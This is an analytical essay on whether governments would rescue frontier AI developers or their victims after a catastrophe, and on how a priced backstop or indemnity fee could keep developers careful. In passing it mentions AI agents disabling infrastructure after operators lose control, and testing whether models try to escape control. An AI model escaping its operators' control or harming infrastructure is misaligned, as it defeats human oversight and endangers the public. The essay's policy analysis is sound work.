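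Several organizations have proposed schemes anyway. Pool Re has done preparatory work on a government-backed cyber catastrophe reinsurer, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft. The British Insurance Brokers' Association called for a backstop in its 2026 manifesto, limited to extreme events with very clear triggers, according to Insurance Times. *How the Proposed UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Can Unlock Growth* (2025), from the think tank ITIF, calls for a state-backed pool alongside compulsory sharing of information about attacks, which would help insurers set prices.

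The government prefers to encourage precautions. Under its Cyber Essentials scheme, organizations that meet a basic security standard receive a certificate, and those with turnover below £20 million also get some cyber insurance automatically. McDonald told Parliament in *Jaguar Land Rover* (McDonald, 2025) that the scheme makes an insurance claim 92 percent less likely. Careful organizations are probably more likely to get certified, so certification may explain only part of the reduction. But tying insurance to precautions gives small companies a reason to improve their security before an attack, which the JLR guarantee did not.

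The proposed reinsurance schemes might not have spared ministers the decision they faced in September 2025. Reinsurance pays only when an insurer owes money, and JLR reportedly had no insurer. A £1.9 billion loss might also have been too small to trigger a scheme meant for catastrophes.

Any scheme whose coverage depends on who carried out the attack would also have to wait for the attacker to be identified, which can take months. A loose group of cybercriminals first claimed responsibility for the JLR attack, but by June 2026 investigators saw Russian involvement, according to The Star's *A US$2.5bil whodunit* (2026). JLR's suppliers could not have waited nine months to learn whether a policy covered them.

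## Whether governments would rescue AI companies or their victims

After an AI catastrophe, a government would very probably help the victims, since Britain and the United States both helped bystanders after ordinary cyberattacks. It is less certain to rescue the company responsible. Most of the public argument about bailing out AI companies is instead about a developer that runs out of money, harming only its investors and suppliers.

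### What an expected rescue requires

According to Trout, charity hazard can affect frontier AI developers only if a catastrophe would be large enough to force the government to respond, and the industry seems so important to the economy or national security that the government would prop it up afterwards.

Trout considers a large enough catastrophe a real risk until someone can rule out the disasters experts warn of. These include criminals using AI to make biological or chemical weapons, and AI agents disabling critical infrastructure, either on a criminal's instructions or because their operators have lost control. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. A real attack would be harder,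 because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

Governments also step in after events much smaller than a catastrophe. The cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy about $2.5 billion, or 0.5% of the losses in the $500 billion example, and ministers still guaranteed a loan within a month. Victims can expect some help whenever the damage is large and visible. The industry's importance mainly affects whether the company responsible gets help too.

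That help need not look like a bailout. Trout points out that the government might provide emergency services without billing the developer, or offer it favorable loans and contracts so that the industry recovers faster. Suppose an accident causes $30 billion of harm, including $5 billion of emergency work that the government does for free. A developer with $100 billion could cover the full amount but pays only $25 billion, which reduces its incentive to prevent the accident by a sixth. In the $500 billion attack, free emergency work would change nothing for the same developer, because it would lose everything either way. Such hidden aid therefore weakens incentives most for accidents that the developer could have afforded.

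Insurers could take over some of the emergency work. Under the Price-Anderson Act, private nuclear insurers keep immediate relief money and claims staff ready. But Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion, or 4 percent of the losses in the $500 billion attack.

### How important the companies had become by late 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day on the stock market in November 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Most of that value consists of profits that investors expect in the future, so Anthropic might not be able to pay for a $500 billion attack the way BP paid for its oil spill.

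Suppose Anthropic caused such an attack and the value of its business halved to $875 billion, before any compensation. It could in principle sell new shares, pay the victims the full $500 billion and leave its existing owners with $375 billion. If regulators instead shut down its models and the business was worth only $100 billion, the victims would be $400 billion short. Trout's point that backlash and bailout partly exclude each other applies to the company, but a backlash could make public money more necessary for victims, because it destroys the profits that would have paid them.

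The companies have also promised to spend far more than they earn. Anthropic had about $895 billion of future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, and $17 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's November 2026 article *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*. The commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate, although revenue had grown twelvefold in a year. In November 2025, OpenAI expected to spend about $1.4 trillion over eight years, Gülen reported in *Altman rejects idea of federal bailout after CFO floats “backstop” proposal* (2025). That averages $175 billion a year, almost nine times OpenAI's annualized revenue at the time.

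Lenders' exposure is growing as well. In late November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system, and called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Reuters reported the warning in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, and included an estimate that the largest cloud companies would issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026. Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in a developer that spends the money on the chipmaker's products. Trouble at one company then spreads more easily to the others, the same risk that made officials unwilling to let large banks fail in 2008.

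However, the cloud companies have large businesses besides AI, so people who buy their bonds may be relying on that income rather than a rescue. Anginer also found no funding advantage among the largest American companies outside finance, so size alone does not bring cheap credit.

Governments depend on the technology too. Palantir's Maven military system reportedly ran Claude during the war on Iran that began in February 2026, according to The Next Web's June 2026 article *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*. At about the same time, the US military was in an open dispute with Anthropic, and OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon. Fortune's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal amid backlash* (2026) reported that the dispute raised the prospect that the government would nationalize an AI lab or force one to supply its technology.

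The episode suggests that the military values frontier AI highly but is willing to quarrel with any one supplier. It also shows that a government has options other than rescuing a company or losing its models. It could take control of the models and let the shareholders lose their money, roughly as Japan kept its national airline flying through bankruptcy.

### What executives and officials have said

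On October 17, 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whether the government would end up insuring AI companies as it does nuclear plants. Altman replied that when something gets big enough, "the federal government is kind of the insurer of last resort", whether or not that role is written down (*Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Conversations with Tyler). He expected the same for AI, but did not expect or want the government to write the companies' insurance policies. Cowen thought the government would inevitably be the insurer of last resort, and worried that it would become the insurer of first resort.

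Altman was describing an implicit backstop. A government that writes an insurance policy can charge a premium and demand precautions, but it misses that chance if it ends up paying without one.

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, raised a different kind of help at a *Wall Street Journal* event on November 5. She said that OpenAI was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps government to finance its infrastructure, and that a government guarantee would lower the cost of borrowing and let a company borrow more against the same asset. For example, if lenders would normally put up $6 billion toward a $10 billion data center, a guarantee might persuade them to lend $8 billion, and the owners would risk $2 billion of their own money instead of $4 billion.

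Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI walks back statement it wants a government backstop* reports that the interviewer asked Friar whether she meant a federal backstop for investment in chips, and she answered "Exactly". Within hours she wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments and that the word had muddied her point. ITPro's *‘Governments should not pick winners or losers’* reports that she had meant that the private sector and the government must both play their part in building industrial capacity.

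David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, responded the next day, "There will be no federal bailout for AI." He wrote that the country had at least five major frontier model companies and that if one failed, others would take its place. Officials also told Bloomberg Law anonymously for *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) that a backstop was not being considered.

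Altman posted a clarification on the same day as Sacks. He wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, and that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions. "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail," he added, as quoted in PC Gamer's *OpenAI's Sam Altman is not looking for government rescue*. But he favored a government-owned reserve of computing power for the government's own use. He also said that OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories, though it had not formally applied for any.

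The post was consistent with what Altman had told Cowen about catastrophic misuse. CIOL's *Let the market decide* (2025) reports that Altman distinguished a company's commercial failure from harm that only a government could deal with, such as a nationwide cyberattack using AI, and accepted that the state would be the insurer of last resort for such harm. He therefore rejected a financial bailout but still expected something like a catastrophe rescue. The developer's incentives depend on whether it would have to repay any of the money, which his statements leave open.

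PC Gamer's article explained Altman's remark to Cowen by comparing it to the 2008 bank rescues, although Cowen had asked about accidents like those at nuclear plants. A government would face quite different demands in the two cases, though they are easy to confuse.

| | A developer cannot pay its debts | A developer's model causes a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs money first | Lenders and suppliers of chips and data centers | Hospitals, businesses and households |
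| What expecting help encourages | Borrowing and building too much | Too little testing and security |
| What officials have said | Sacks ruled out a bailout | Sacks's statement did not mention victims |
| What Altman has said | The company should fail | The government ends up as insurer of last resort |

In October 2025 OpenAI had asked the White House for other public support, in the form of grants, loans or loan guarantees for American production of electrical equipment used by AI data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman distances OpenAI from data center bailout talk*. Senator Elizabeth Warren was suspicious of its requests and suggested, in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), that OpenAI might be deliberately entangling itself with the government and the economy so that officials would have to step in. She asked Sacks and another official whether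 they had planned any "explicit or implicit backstop". In January 2026 she asked Altman when OpenAI would seek a taxpayer bailout, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

An implicit backstop can exist without a plan, though, so officials could truthfully tell Warren that they had no plan. Treasury Secretary Snow denied that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had a guarantee, and five years later the government rescued both. A denial is easy to make and does not bind the next administration. Sacks's denial is fair evidence of what he intended in 2025, but weak evidence of what a president would do with payment networks down and markets falling.

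### Whether a rival could replace a failed developer

Sacks's argument about replacement works well when one developer fails for ordinary commercial reasons. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout*, describes technology companies as groups of talented people and says it is useful for them to disperse when a company fails. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in 2023, almost every employee threatened to move to Microsoft. Someone else could also buy a bankrupt developer's chips and data centers.

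A rival that takes over a failed company's customers doesn't have to honor that company's contracts. OpenAI has large deals with Oracle, Broadcom, Nvidia and Amazon, and Axios' *OpenAI isn't too big to fail. It's bigger* (2025) warned that the company had become central enough to put other companies and investors at significant risk. Leicht, in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, similarly wrote that the failure of the leading developers had begun to feel unthinkable. Lehman Brothers also had competitors that could have served its clients, but officials feared for the companies that had lent to it or traded with it.

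The journalist Sebastian Mallaby told Prof G Media in *This Is How OpenAI Goes Broke* that there was a real chance OpenAI would run out of money within 18 months. If that happened while its rivals were healthy, it would be a fair test of Sacks's prediction, and a refusal to rescue OpenAI might be bearable.

Competitors can't replace a failed AI developer if the same shock brings them down too. Suppose each of five companies has a 10 percent chance of failing in a given year. If their failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is 1 in 100,000. If there is also a 2 percent chance of a shock that brings down all of them, the chance that all five fail is at least 1 in 50, or 2,000 times as high. Adding a sixth company would make it less likely that all of them fail independently, but it would not reduce the chance of the shared shock.

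AI companies could all get into trouble at once if investors refused to finance any of them after a market crash. A catastrophe at one company could have the same effect. The companies build their models in similar ways, so a dangerous flaw in one model may exist in others, and regulators who don't yet understand what went wrong might suspend them all. After the Fukushima accident, Japan's other nuclear operators also lost the use of their reactors.

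The government would then have to decide whether the country could do without the whole industry. Competition with China would push it toward a rescue. The journalist Shakeel Hashim, whom Albergotti quotes as a dissenting voice, argues that if winning the AI race is a matter of survival, public backstops are the natural conclusion. A government that believed this might let one developer fail in a normal year but support all of them after a crash.

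Even if another company took over the failed developer's models the next morning, the hospitals in the $500 billion attack would still be owed $400 billion. Sacks's argument is about keeping AI services available, so it is no reason to expect the government to refuse to help the victims.

### Campaigns to refuse a bailout

During 2026, several groups tried to make it more believable that the government would refuse to rescue AI companies. In its campaign *No Bailouts for the AI Billionaires*, the political action committee The People United asks Americans to demand that their representatives publicly pledge not to bail out AI companies that fail. On November 20, as Nvidia's share price fell, watchdogs urged lawmakers to rule out a bailout of the industry, according to Common Dreams' *‘Not One Dollar’* (2026). Sherer's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report for the Open Markets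 Institute, advises policymakers to prepare now to resist demands for money after a market collapse.

Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argue in *An AI Bailout Will Be a 'Which Side Are You On' Moment* that Democrats could build a lasting majority if the AI industry fails, but only if they refuse to bail it out. Voters rewarded disaster relief payments that went mostly to individuals, which offers some support for this claim.

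Public pledges not to bail out AI developers could make a rescue politically harder, and lenders who believed the pledges would charge developers higher interest. But governments might break these pledges in a crisis. In September 2008 the US House of Representatives voted down a bill to create the Troubled Asset Relief Program. Share prices plunged, and the House passed a revised bill four days later.

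A pledge not to bail out AI companies would also leave many kinds of help available. The government could support the banks that had lent to a developer, guarantee loans to its suppliers or award it generous contracts. The campaigns are mainly about a market collapse, and a lawmaker could keep such a pledge and still vote to compensate the victims of an AI-enabled attack. Allowing this is probably sensible, because refusing compensation would punish people who had little control over the developer's safety work. But the pledges would have little effect on the incentive to prevent a catastrophe unless they also covered aid to the developer and its creditors after one.

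### Public stakes in AI companies

A government could instead own part of the companies it may have to rescue. Cowen raised this with Altman in 2025, pointing to the government's new shareholdings in Intel and in companies that mine lithium and rare earths. Altman could imagine the government becoming more involved in AI companies, but thought that companies should do the work. The People United says that OpenAI has since proposed giving the government a multibillion-dollar stake in itself, and quotes Trump as calling stakes in AI companies "a beautiful thing". People on both the right and the left oppose such stakes. Kyrylenko (2026), in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, objects that the stakes would concentrate more power in Washington.

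A government stake in an AI developer lets taxpayers share in its profits, but it is a poor way to charge for a backstop. The stake stays at 10 percent, say, even if the company becomes more careless, whereas a premium based on risk would rise. The stake also loses value when the government needs the money. Suppose the government owns 10 percent of a developer worth $1 trillion, and a $500 billion attack cuts the company's value to $200 billion before any compensation. Even if the full $200 billion goes to the victims, they are still short $300 billion, and the government's stake is worth nothing.

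Government ownership of a stake in the developer could also make a rescue more likely. Officials who let the developer fail would have to explain the loss of a public investment. Lenders might also take the stake as a sign of government support, as they did with Fannie Mae's small credit line at the Treasury.

Government ownership of shares in the developer could also weaken regulation. If a safety rule delayed the developer's next model and reduced the company's value by 5 percent, the government would lose $5 billion. The Japanese government has a similar conflict of interest at TEPCO, because it decides how strictly to regulate the company's reactors and needs a much higher share price to recover its money.

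When the government takes a stake in a company it rescues, the existing shareholders own a smaller share of it. A developer's owners would therefore have more reason to avoid a rescue if they expected the government to take most of the company, as it did with AIG in 2008, than if they expected it to take only a few warrants, as it did with the airlines in 2020.

### Whether developers or lenders already count on a rescue

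Nobody has proven that AI developers or their lenders act on an expected rescue. Trout argues that the conditions for charity hazard are increasingly present, but does not measure any effect on safety work, borrowing costs or insurance. Altman's and Friar's remarks show that senior people at OpenAI had thought about public money, but not that the company tested its models less because of it.

Carelessness by AI companies would not prove that they expect a bailout, because Trout gives several other reasons why they might be careless. Founders of technology companies tend to be overconfident, and the developers are racing for market share. The company willing to build the most powerful AI agents fastest is also likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger, so it would cut corners even if it was certain that nobody would rescue it.

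Researchers could use the methods they have used on banks to test whether Sacks's statement affected lenders. Suppose a developer has a 5 percent chance of defaulting each year, and its creditors would then lose 60 percent of their money. By the formula that Deen and Dimitrov use, the spread on its debt is 300 basis points if nobody expects a rescue and 210 if lenders think one is 30 percent likely. If Sacks's statement had halved that likelihood, the spread would have risen to 255 basis points. That increase would cost $225 million a year on $50 billion of debt and should be visible in bond prices. If prices did not move, lenders might never have expected a rescue, or they might not have believed Sacks.

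Stock market listings make such research easier. Once options on a developer's shares are traded, researchers can use their prices to help separate the developer's risk of failure from its chance of rescue, as Falasconi did for banks.

Bond prices would still reveal little about whether lenders expect a rescue after a catastrophe. A lender may expect the government to save a developer that has overspent but not one whose model has shut down the country's hospitals. To find out whether the prospect of a catastrophe rescue makes developers less careful, researchers would need to compare how much companies with different expectations of help spend on safety and how much insurance they buy. That would be difficult even with full access to the companies' accounts, because there are only a handful of frontier developers, all under the same few governments.

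### Catastrophes after which nobody could pay

No rescue is possible after an existential catastrophe, one that kills everyone or permanently destroys humanity's prospects. A developer cannot expect government money after such an event, so charity hazard gives it no direct reason to accept the risk. Liability would not deter it either, because no court would be left to order compensation. The developer's people would die with everyone else, which gives them a strong reason to be careful if they believe the danger is real.

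An expected rescue could still increase the risk of an existential accident indirectly. Some precautions, such as testing whether a model would try to escape its operators' control, guard against both a $500 billion accident and an existential one. A developer that tests less because taxpayers would bear part of the smaller loss also does less to prevent the larger one.

Some disasters that humanity would survive could still leave a government unable to pay. In Europe, lenders seem to expect less help for a large bank when its home government's credit looks weak. An attack that stopped a country from collecting taxes or making payments would raise the same doubt about any promise to its victims, even one written into law.

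## An unpromised rescue compared with a priced backstop for AI

If a government will probably pay after an AI catastrophe, it could promise this in advance and charge developers for the protection. Developers might then be more or less careful than if they were hoping for a free rescue, depending on how closely the charge matches each developer's own risk.

### What a safety measure is worth to a developer

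Suppose a developer with $40 billion has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $200 billion loss. A safety measure that costs $500 million a year would halve that chance. This would cut society's expected loss from $2 billion a year to $1 billion, saving twice what the measure costs.

The developer can lose only its $40 billion, so without a rescue the measure saves it an average of $200 million a year, and the developer doesn't buy it. That doesn't change if the government pays victims the other $160 billion. But if the developer expects a rescue to preserve three quarters of its assets, it can lose only $10 billion, and the measure saves it an average of $50 million a year.

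A government that covered the whole $200 billion could charge an accurate fee of $2 billion a year, and $1 billion once the developer had adopted the measure. A real fee would probably fall by less than that. Let k be the fraction of the true change in risk that shows up in the fee. The government could also leave the first part of any loss with the developer. The developer's yearly saving from the measure is then

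saving = Δp × [D + k × (L − D)]

Here Δp is the fall in the yearly chance of a catastrophe (0.005), L is the loss, and D is the part of the loss that the developer bears.

| Arrangement | Developer's yearly saving | Does it buy the measure? |
|---|---|---|
| No rescue | $200 million | No |
| Government pays victims the excess | $200 million | No |
| Rescue preserves three quarters of the developer's assets | $50 million | No |
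| Full cover for a flat fee | $0 | No |
| Full cover for a risk-based fee | k × $1 billion | Only if k is above 0.5 |
| Risk-based cover above the first $40 billion | $200 million + k × $800 million | Only if k is above 0.375 |

Full cover in exchange for a risk-based fee gives the developer a stronger incentive than the expected rescue if k is above 0.05, and a stronger incentive than no rescue if k is above 0.2. Even a very crude risk-based fee therefore improves on a generous free rescue, but the fee must be fairly accurate for the developer to buy the measure.

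Pricing is easier if the developer bears the first $40 billion of losses, because even a flat fee then leaves it as careful as it would be with no rescue. The government would have to make this cover compulsory, though. An accurate fee for the remaining $160 billion would be $1.6 billion a year, and the developer would get nothing for it, because without the cover its victims would bear those losses.

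### A developer that could pay in full

A richer developer might face the same risk but have enough money to pay the whole $200 billion. If it expects no rescue, the measure saves it $1 billion a year, so it buys the measure. If it expects the government to cover a share r of the loss, the measure saves it (1 − r) × $1 billion a year. It therefore buys the measure unless it expects the government to cover at least half the loss.

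The hope of a rescue, or a badly priced promise of one, can do more damage at the richer developer than at the poorer one, which was not going to buy the measure anyway. With full cover and a k of 0.3, the measure would save the richer developer only $300 million, so the developer would not buy it, though it otherwise would have. The government could avoid this by leaving more of the loss with developers that can afford it. If the richer developer bears the first $100 billion, the measure saves it $500 million plus k × $500 million, so any fee that responds to the measure at all is enough to make it worth buying.

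These calculations assume that the developer knows its own risk. A founder who puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100 would value the measure at $10 million, even at a company that could pay in full. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) argues that compulsory insurance helps because it turns a very uncertain future cost into a definite present one. A founder who thinks the premium is absurd still has to pay it, and can still lower it.

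### The nuclear fee

The US government charged nuclear operators a fee for indemnity under the Price-Anderson Act, calculated by multiplying each reactor's maximum power output by a fixed rate. Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules include a rate of $6 a year per thousand kilowatts of thermal capacity for indemnities of $1 million to $99 million, with a minimum fee of $100. At that rate, a reactor licensed to produce 3 million kilowatts of heat would pay $18,000 a year.

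An operator that trained its staff better or replaced worn valves paid the same fee as one that didn't. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, concludes that the fee could have encouraged care only in the choice of reactor size at the design stage. In the terms of the worked example, k was above zero for building a smaller reactor and zero for everything else. The government later phased out this indemnity and made the industry share its own losses instead, a change Trout attributes to concern about charity hazard.

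Private insurers priced the same industry more carefully. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and adjusts each premium using a rating from those inspections. Insurers also seem to have judged the danger better. In the 1970s they estimated about one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, while the latest government report at the time gave a figure of one per 20,000. Trout (2026) reports in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that the insurers' figure was within the right order of magnitude.

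The government's estimate was lower by a factor of 50. If officials underestimated the AI risk in the example by the same factor, they would charge $40 million for full cover instead of $2 billion. The safety measure would then save the developer only $20 million, less than it saves a developer that expects the free rescue.

One good estimate about reactors doesn't show that insurers could price frontier AI. The technology changes within months, and developers have most of the expertise. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, to whom Trout responds, doubt that liability insurers will price AI coverage in a way that encourages companies to reduce risk. Insurers have little money at stake so far. Specialist AI policies cover at most $50 million per customer, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report by the think tank CSIS,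 and many ordinary insurers are excluding AI altogether.

Trout replies that crude prices still have some use. A premium based on a company's size and how widely it deploys its models doesn't reward safeguards, so it wouldn't lead a developer to buy the $500 million measure. But it does make each additional deployment cost more. Developers may then build and release less, which reduces risk. This matters if competition is pushing them to release models too quickly.

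### A survey that pays for honest answers

Trout's 2024 proposal for AI is a compulsory indemnity program with a fee for each training run. It would work in five steps:

1. Every developer that trains a model with more than a set amount of effective compute must join. Effective compute is the number of calculations used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms.
2. A government agency estimates how much harm various disasters would do.
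3. At regular intervals, perhaps yearly, the agency surveys experts on how likely each disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of compute. Developers have to answer too, but most respondents are independent.
4. The agency uses the answers to set a scale of fees until the next survey.
5. A developer pays the fee before each training run, and the government indemnifies it against the disasters.

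The agency can't reward experts for being right, since the disasters are rare and some would leave nobody to collect the reward. Trout would instead use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method the psychologist Dražen Prelec published in 2004. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts how everyone else will answer. The method then pays more for answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted:

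information score = log(actual share ÷ predicted share)

Suppose the agency asks for the yearly chance of a particular disaster and offers three ranges.

| Answer | Share who chose it | Average predicted share | Information score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | 50% | 65% | −0.26 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Above 1% | 30% | 15% | 0.69 |

People who chose "above 1%" get the highest score, although most respondents disagreed. Respondents also earn something for accurately predicting the others' answers.

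This encourages honesty because people treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. An expert who privately believes the risk is above 1 percent will usually expect that view to be surprisingly common, meaning more common than other respondents predict, and so does best by reporting it. The argument works only if the expert believes that a large enough majority of the others will be honest.

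Developers have a financial reason to understate the danger. Lowering a $2 billion fee by 1 percent would save a developer $20 million, so the payment for honesty would have to be larger than that. As an alternative, Trout suggests ignoring each developer's own answers when calculating its fee. Understating the risk would then help only its competitors, unless all the developers agreed to do it. But a developer might now exaggerate the risk to raise its competitors' fees. Trout would also fine collusion heavily, reward whistleblowers, and bar developers from polling the experts just before the survey, since the method depends on respondents not already knowing what the others think.

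Even honest answers may be wrong. The scores depend only on what other respondents say, so the survey cannot correct a mistake that most experts share. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing, although the available studies fit the theory.

A more basic problem is that the proposed survey question is about models trained with a given amount of compute, so two developers that use the same amount could pay the same fee, however different their safeguards. If one of five similar developers halves its risk, the industry's average risk falls by a tenth. If the experts notice, each developer's fee also falls by a tenth, from $2 billion to $1.8 billion. The developer that paid for the safety measure gets back $200 million, so k is only 0.2.

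The agency could ask about each developer separately, and Trout mentions individualized fees. But independent experts would then need to know how each company's safeguards work. One of the scheme's attractions is that developers could contribute what they know about their own models without revealing the secrets behind it. The agency would be ignoring those answers if it excluded developers from setting their own fees.

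Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research, using a formula called quadratic financing. The government tops up private contributions to a project so that its total budget equals the square of the sum of the contributions' square roots. If four developers each give $1 million, the project gets $16 million, whereas a project with a single $4 million contribution gets no top-up. Research that several companies find useful therefore gets more government money, but a company also has a reason to pose as several contributors.

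The government can collect a fee even for risks that nobody would survive to litigate, which is not possible with any form of payment after a disaster. Trout says the program can also be seen as a Pigouvian tax, a tax equal to the harm an activity imposes on others. A government could therefore charge the fee without promising the developer anything. In the worked example, a tax based on the $160 billion that the developer cannot pay would encourage the same care as a backstop for that amount, because the price is what makes the developer careful. The promise in a backstop mainly helps the victims.

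The law professor Gabriel Weil would have courts price the risk instead. If an AI system caused a smaller harm that suggested a risk of an uninsurable disaster, the developer would owe punitive damages for that larger risk. Trout objects that juries would estimate the risk erratically, and that developers might consider it safer to invest in good lawyers than in good safeguards.

### Asking insurers to estimate AI disasters

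Setting the fee requires an estimate of how much damage an AI disaster could do. In August 2026, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit proposed that the US government get one from insurers, as it already does for terrorism. Each year the Treasury describes a hypothetical attack in detail and asks insurers what it would cost them. All but the smallest insurers have been required to respond since 2017, and at least 90 percent of them do.

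In the 2026 exercise, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over several data centers in Virginia and attack a large cloud provider with malware at about the same time. The Treasury gives insurers the crash coordinates and tells them to assume that cloud service returns within a week. The insurers estimate losses such as damaged property and disability claims, and work out how much they and the government would each pay. The whole terrorism insurance program costs $4–7 million a year to run, so a similar exercise for AI would probably be cheap.

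Carpenter and colleagues concede that AI catastrophes might be much larger than terrorist attacks and might trigger one another, but they argue that many of the losses would be of familiar kinds. An insurer that can estimate what a week without cloud computing would cost doesn't need to know whether an AI system caused the outage.

Such an exercise would supply only part of the price, however. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, write the total loss from catastrophes up to time t as

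X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + ... + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of catastrophes by time t, and each Z is the loss from one of them. The terrorism exercise estimates Z. In the worked example, it could produce the $200 billion figure, but it couldn't produce the 1 percent chance or show that the safety measure halves that chance. Without those, the government can estimate how much money it might need, but it can't reward one developer for being safer than another.

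*Dark Speculation* therefore proposes that underwriters estimate probabilities as well. One team would write detailed scenarios, a separate team of underwriters would assign likelihoods and losses to them, and the two would repeat the process regularly. The teams are presumably kept separate because people who have spent weeks on a vivid story may come to find it likely. The process should also uncover disasters that nobody had considered, which would otherwise carry no fee and no reward for preventing them.

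### What government could ask for in return

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that a government that commits to a backstop in advance can demand something in return, such as security measures, disclosure or premiums. Employees of insurers and AI companies, which would benefit from a public backstop, helped write the report. Still, the point about timing is sound, because any conditions a government attaches to its money after a catastrophe can only affect what the developer does next.

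Conditions on cover could also make precise pricing less important. If the government required the $500 million safety measure for cover, the developer would have to adopt it whatever k was. Cyber insurers similarly refuse to cover companies without multi-factor authentication. Trout and colleagues add that governments could help private insurers set prices by sharing summary results from classified tests of AI models, which the insurers cannot run themselves.

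But a government can also require safety measures by law without promising a backstop, so the bargain helps only if developers want the backstop enough to accept rules they would otherwise resist. Nuclear companies and their insurers told the government that commercial nuclear power wouldn't be viable without a public backstop. AI developers, however, have raised and spent enormous sums without one, and any that already expect a free rescue have little reason to pay for a promised one.

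CSIS would prepare a backstop now but wait to create it until an incident database has produced some loss data. It warns that a backstop created sooner would be "authorized in the dark". The data would help in estimating the risk of common failures, but even a thousand small incidents may be of little use in estimating the chance of a catastrophe. CSIS also wants the law to define in advance which events qualify and who certifies them. The drug company Merck and its insurers disagreed over whether a war exclusion applied to the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, and they did not settle the dispute, worth about $1.4 billion, until January 2024.

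By the accounting that Lucas applied to the 2008 rescues, a free guarantee has a cost even if it never pays out. A free guarantee against a 1 percent annual chance of a $160 billion loss is worth at least $1.6 billion a year to those it protects, even in years without a loss. By this measure, CSIS is wrong to say that the backstop would cost nothing if private insurance turned out to be sufficient and the backstop never paid out.

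### The case against a promise

An explicit promise of rescue could weaken a developer's incentive to invest in safety by removing its doubt about being rescued. Suppose the developer with $40 billion sees only a one-in-four chance of the rescue that preserves three quarters of its assets. On average it expects to lose $32.5 billion in a catastrophe, so the safety measure saves it about $163 million a year. If the government then promises full cover and charges a fee with a k of 0.1, the saving falls to $100 million. If the developer had been certain of the partial rescue, the same promise and fee would have strengthened its incentive. As with deposit insurance and flood aid, the effect of a promise depends on what people expected without it.

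A promised backstop can also protect a developer more than an improvised rescue would. CSIS cites a plan with roughly $500 million of private insurance, then an industry pool in the low tens of billions, then the government. If five equal developers shared a $30 billion pool, and the law capped their liability at that amount, as Price-Anderson does for nuclear operators, the developer that caused the catastrophe would lose about $6 billion instead of $40 billion. The safety measure would save it $30 million a year, compared with $50 million under the generous unpromised rescue. It would save all five together $150 million a year, so they would have no reason to buy it jointly either.

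Political pressure could also keep the price of an AI backstop too low. The United States charges too little for flood insurance and nothing in advance for its terrorism backstop, and the sponsors of the pandemic bill dropped its premiums before introducing it. A few AI developers facing charges of $2 billion a year would lobby hard for a discount.

The developer's incentive depends on the form of the discount as well as its size. If Congress halved every fee, the developer would pay $1 billion without the safety measure and $500 million with it, so k would fall to 0.5 and the measure would barely pay for itself. If Congress instead took $1 billion off every bill, the developer would pay $1 billion without the measure and nothing with it. Taxpayers would lose more money on the careful developer, but its full incentive would remain. Politicians under pressure may overlook the difference.

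An explicit backstop has a limit, and losses above it still depend on an implicit one. The American nuclear scheme provides about $16.3 billion for each accident, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Congress would have to approve any compensation beyond that, and the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2018) notes that the law doesn't specify where the money would come from. TEPCO's compensation for the Fukushima accident already totals nearly five times the American limit.

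A coverage limit also weakens the fee's incentive for safety. Suppose an AI backstop with a perfectly accurate fee covers losses up to $200 billion, and a safety measure prevents a $500 billion catastrophe. The fee rewards the developer for only $200 billion of the prevented loss, so k is effectively 0.4. Trout argues that raising a liability cap far above $200 billion would probably not make developers more careful, and would only make them do less. Trout gives no data for this. If a developer can't make a very dangerous model safer, doing less may also be the right response.

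These objections are serious for the kind of backstop that Congress has usually created, but none of them counts much against a compulsory, risk-based fee that leaves developers' own assets at stake.

### Refusing to rescue the company

The government could instead try to convince everyone that it will not rescue a developer. If everyone fully believed this, the safety measure would save the developer with $40 billion more money, $200 million instead of $50 million, but still too little for it to buy the measure. Refusing to help the victims as well would not increase the saving.

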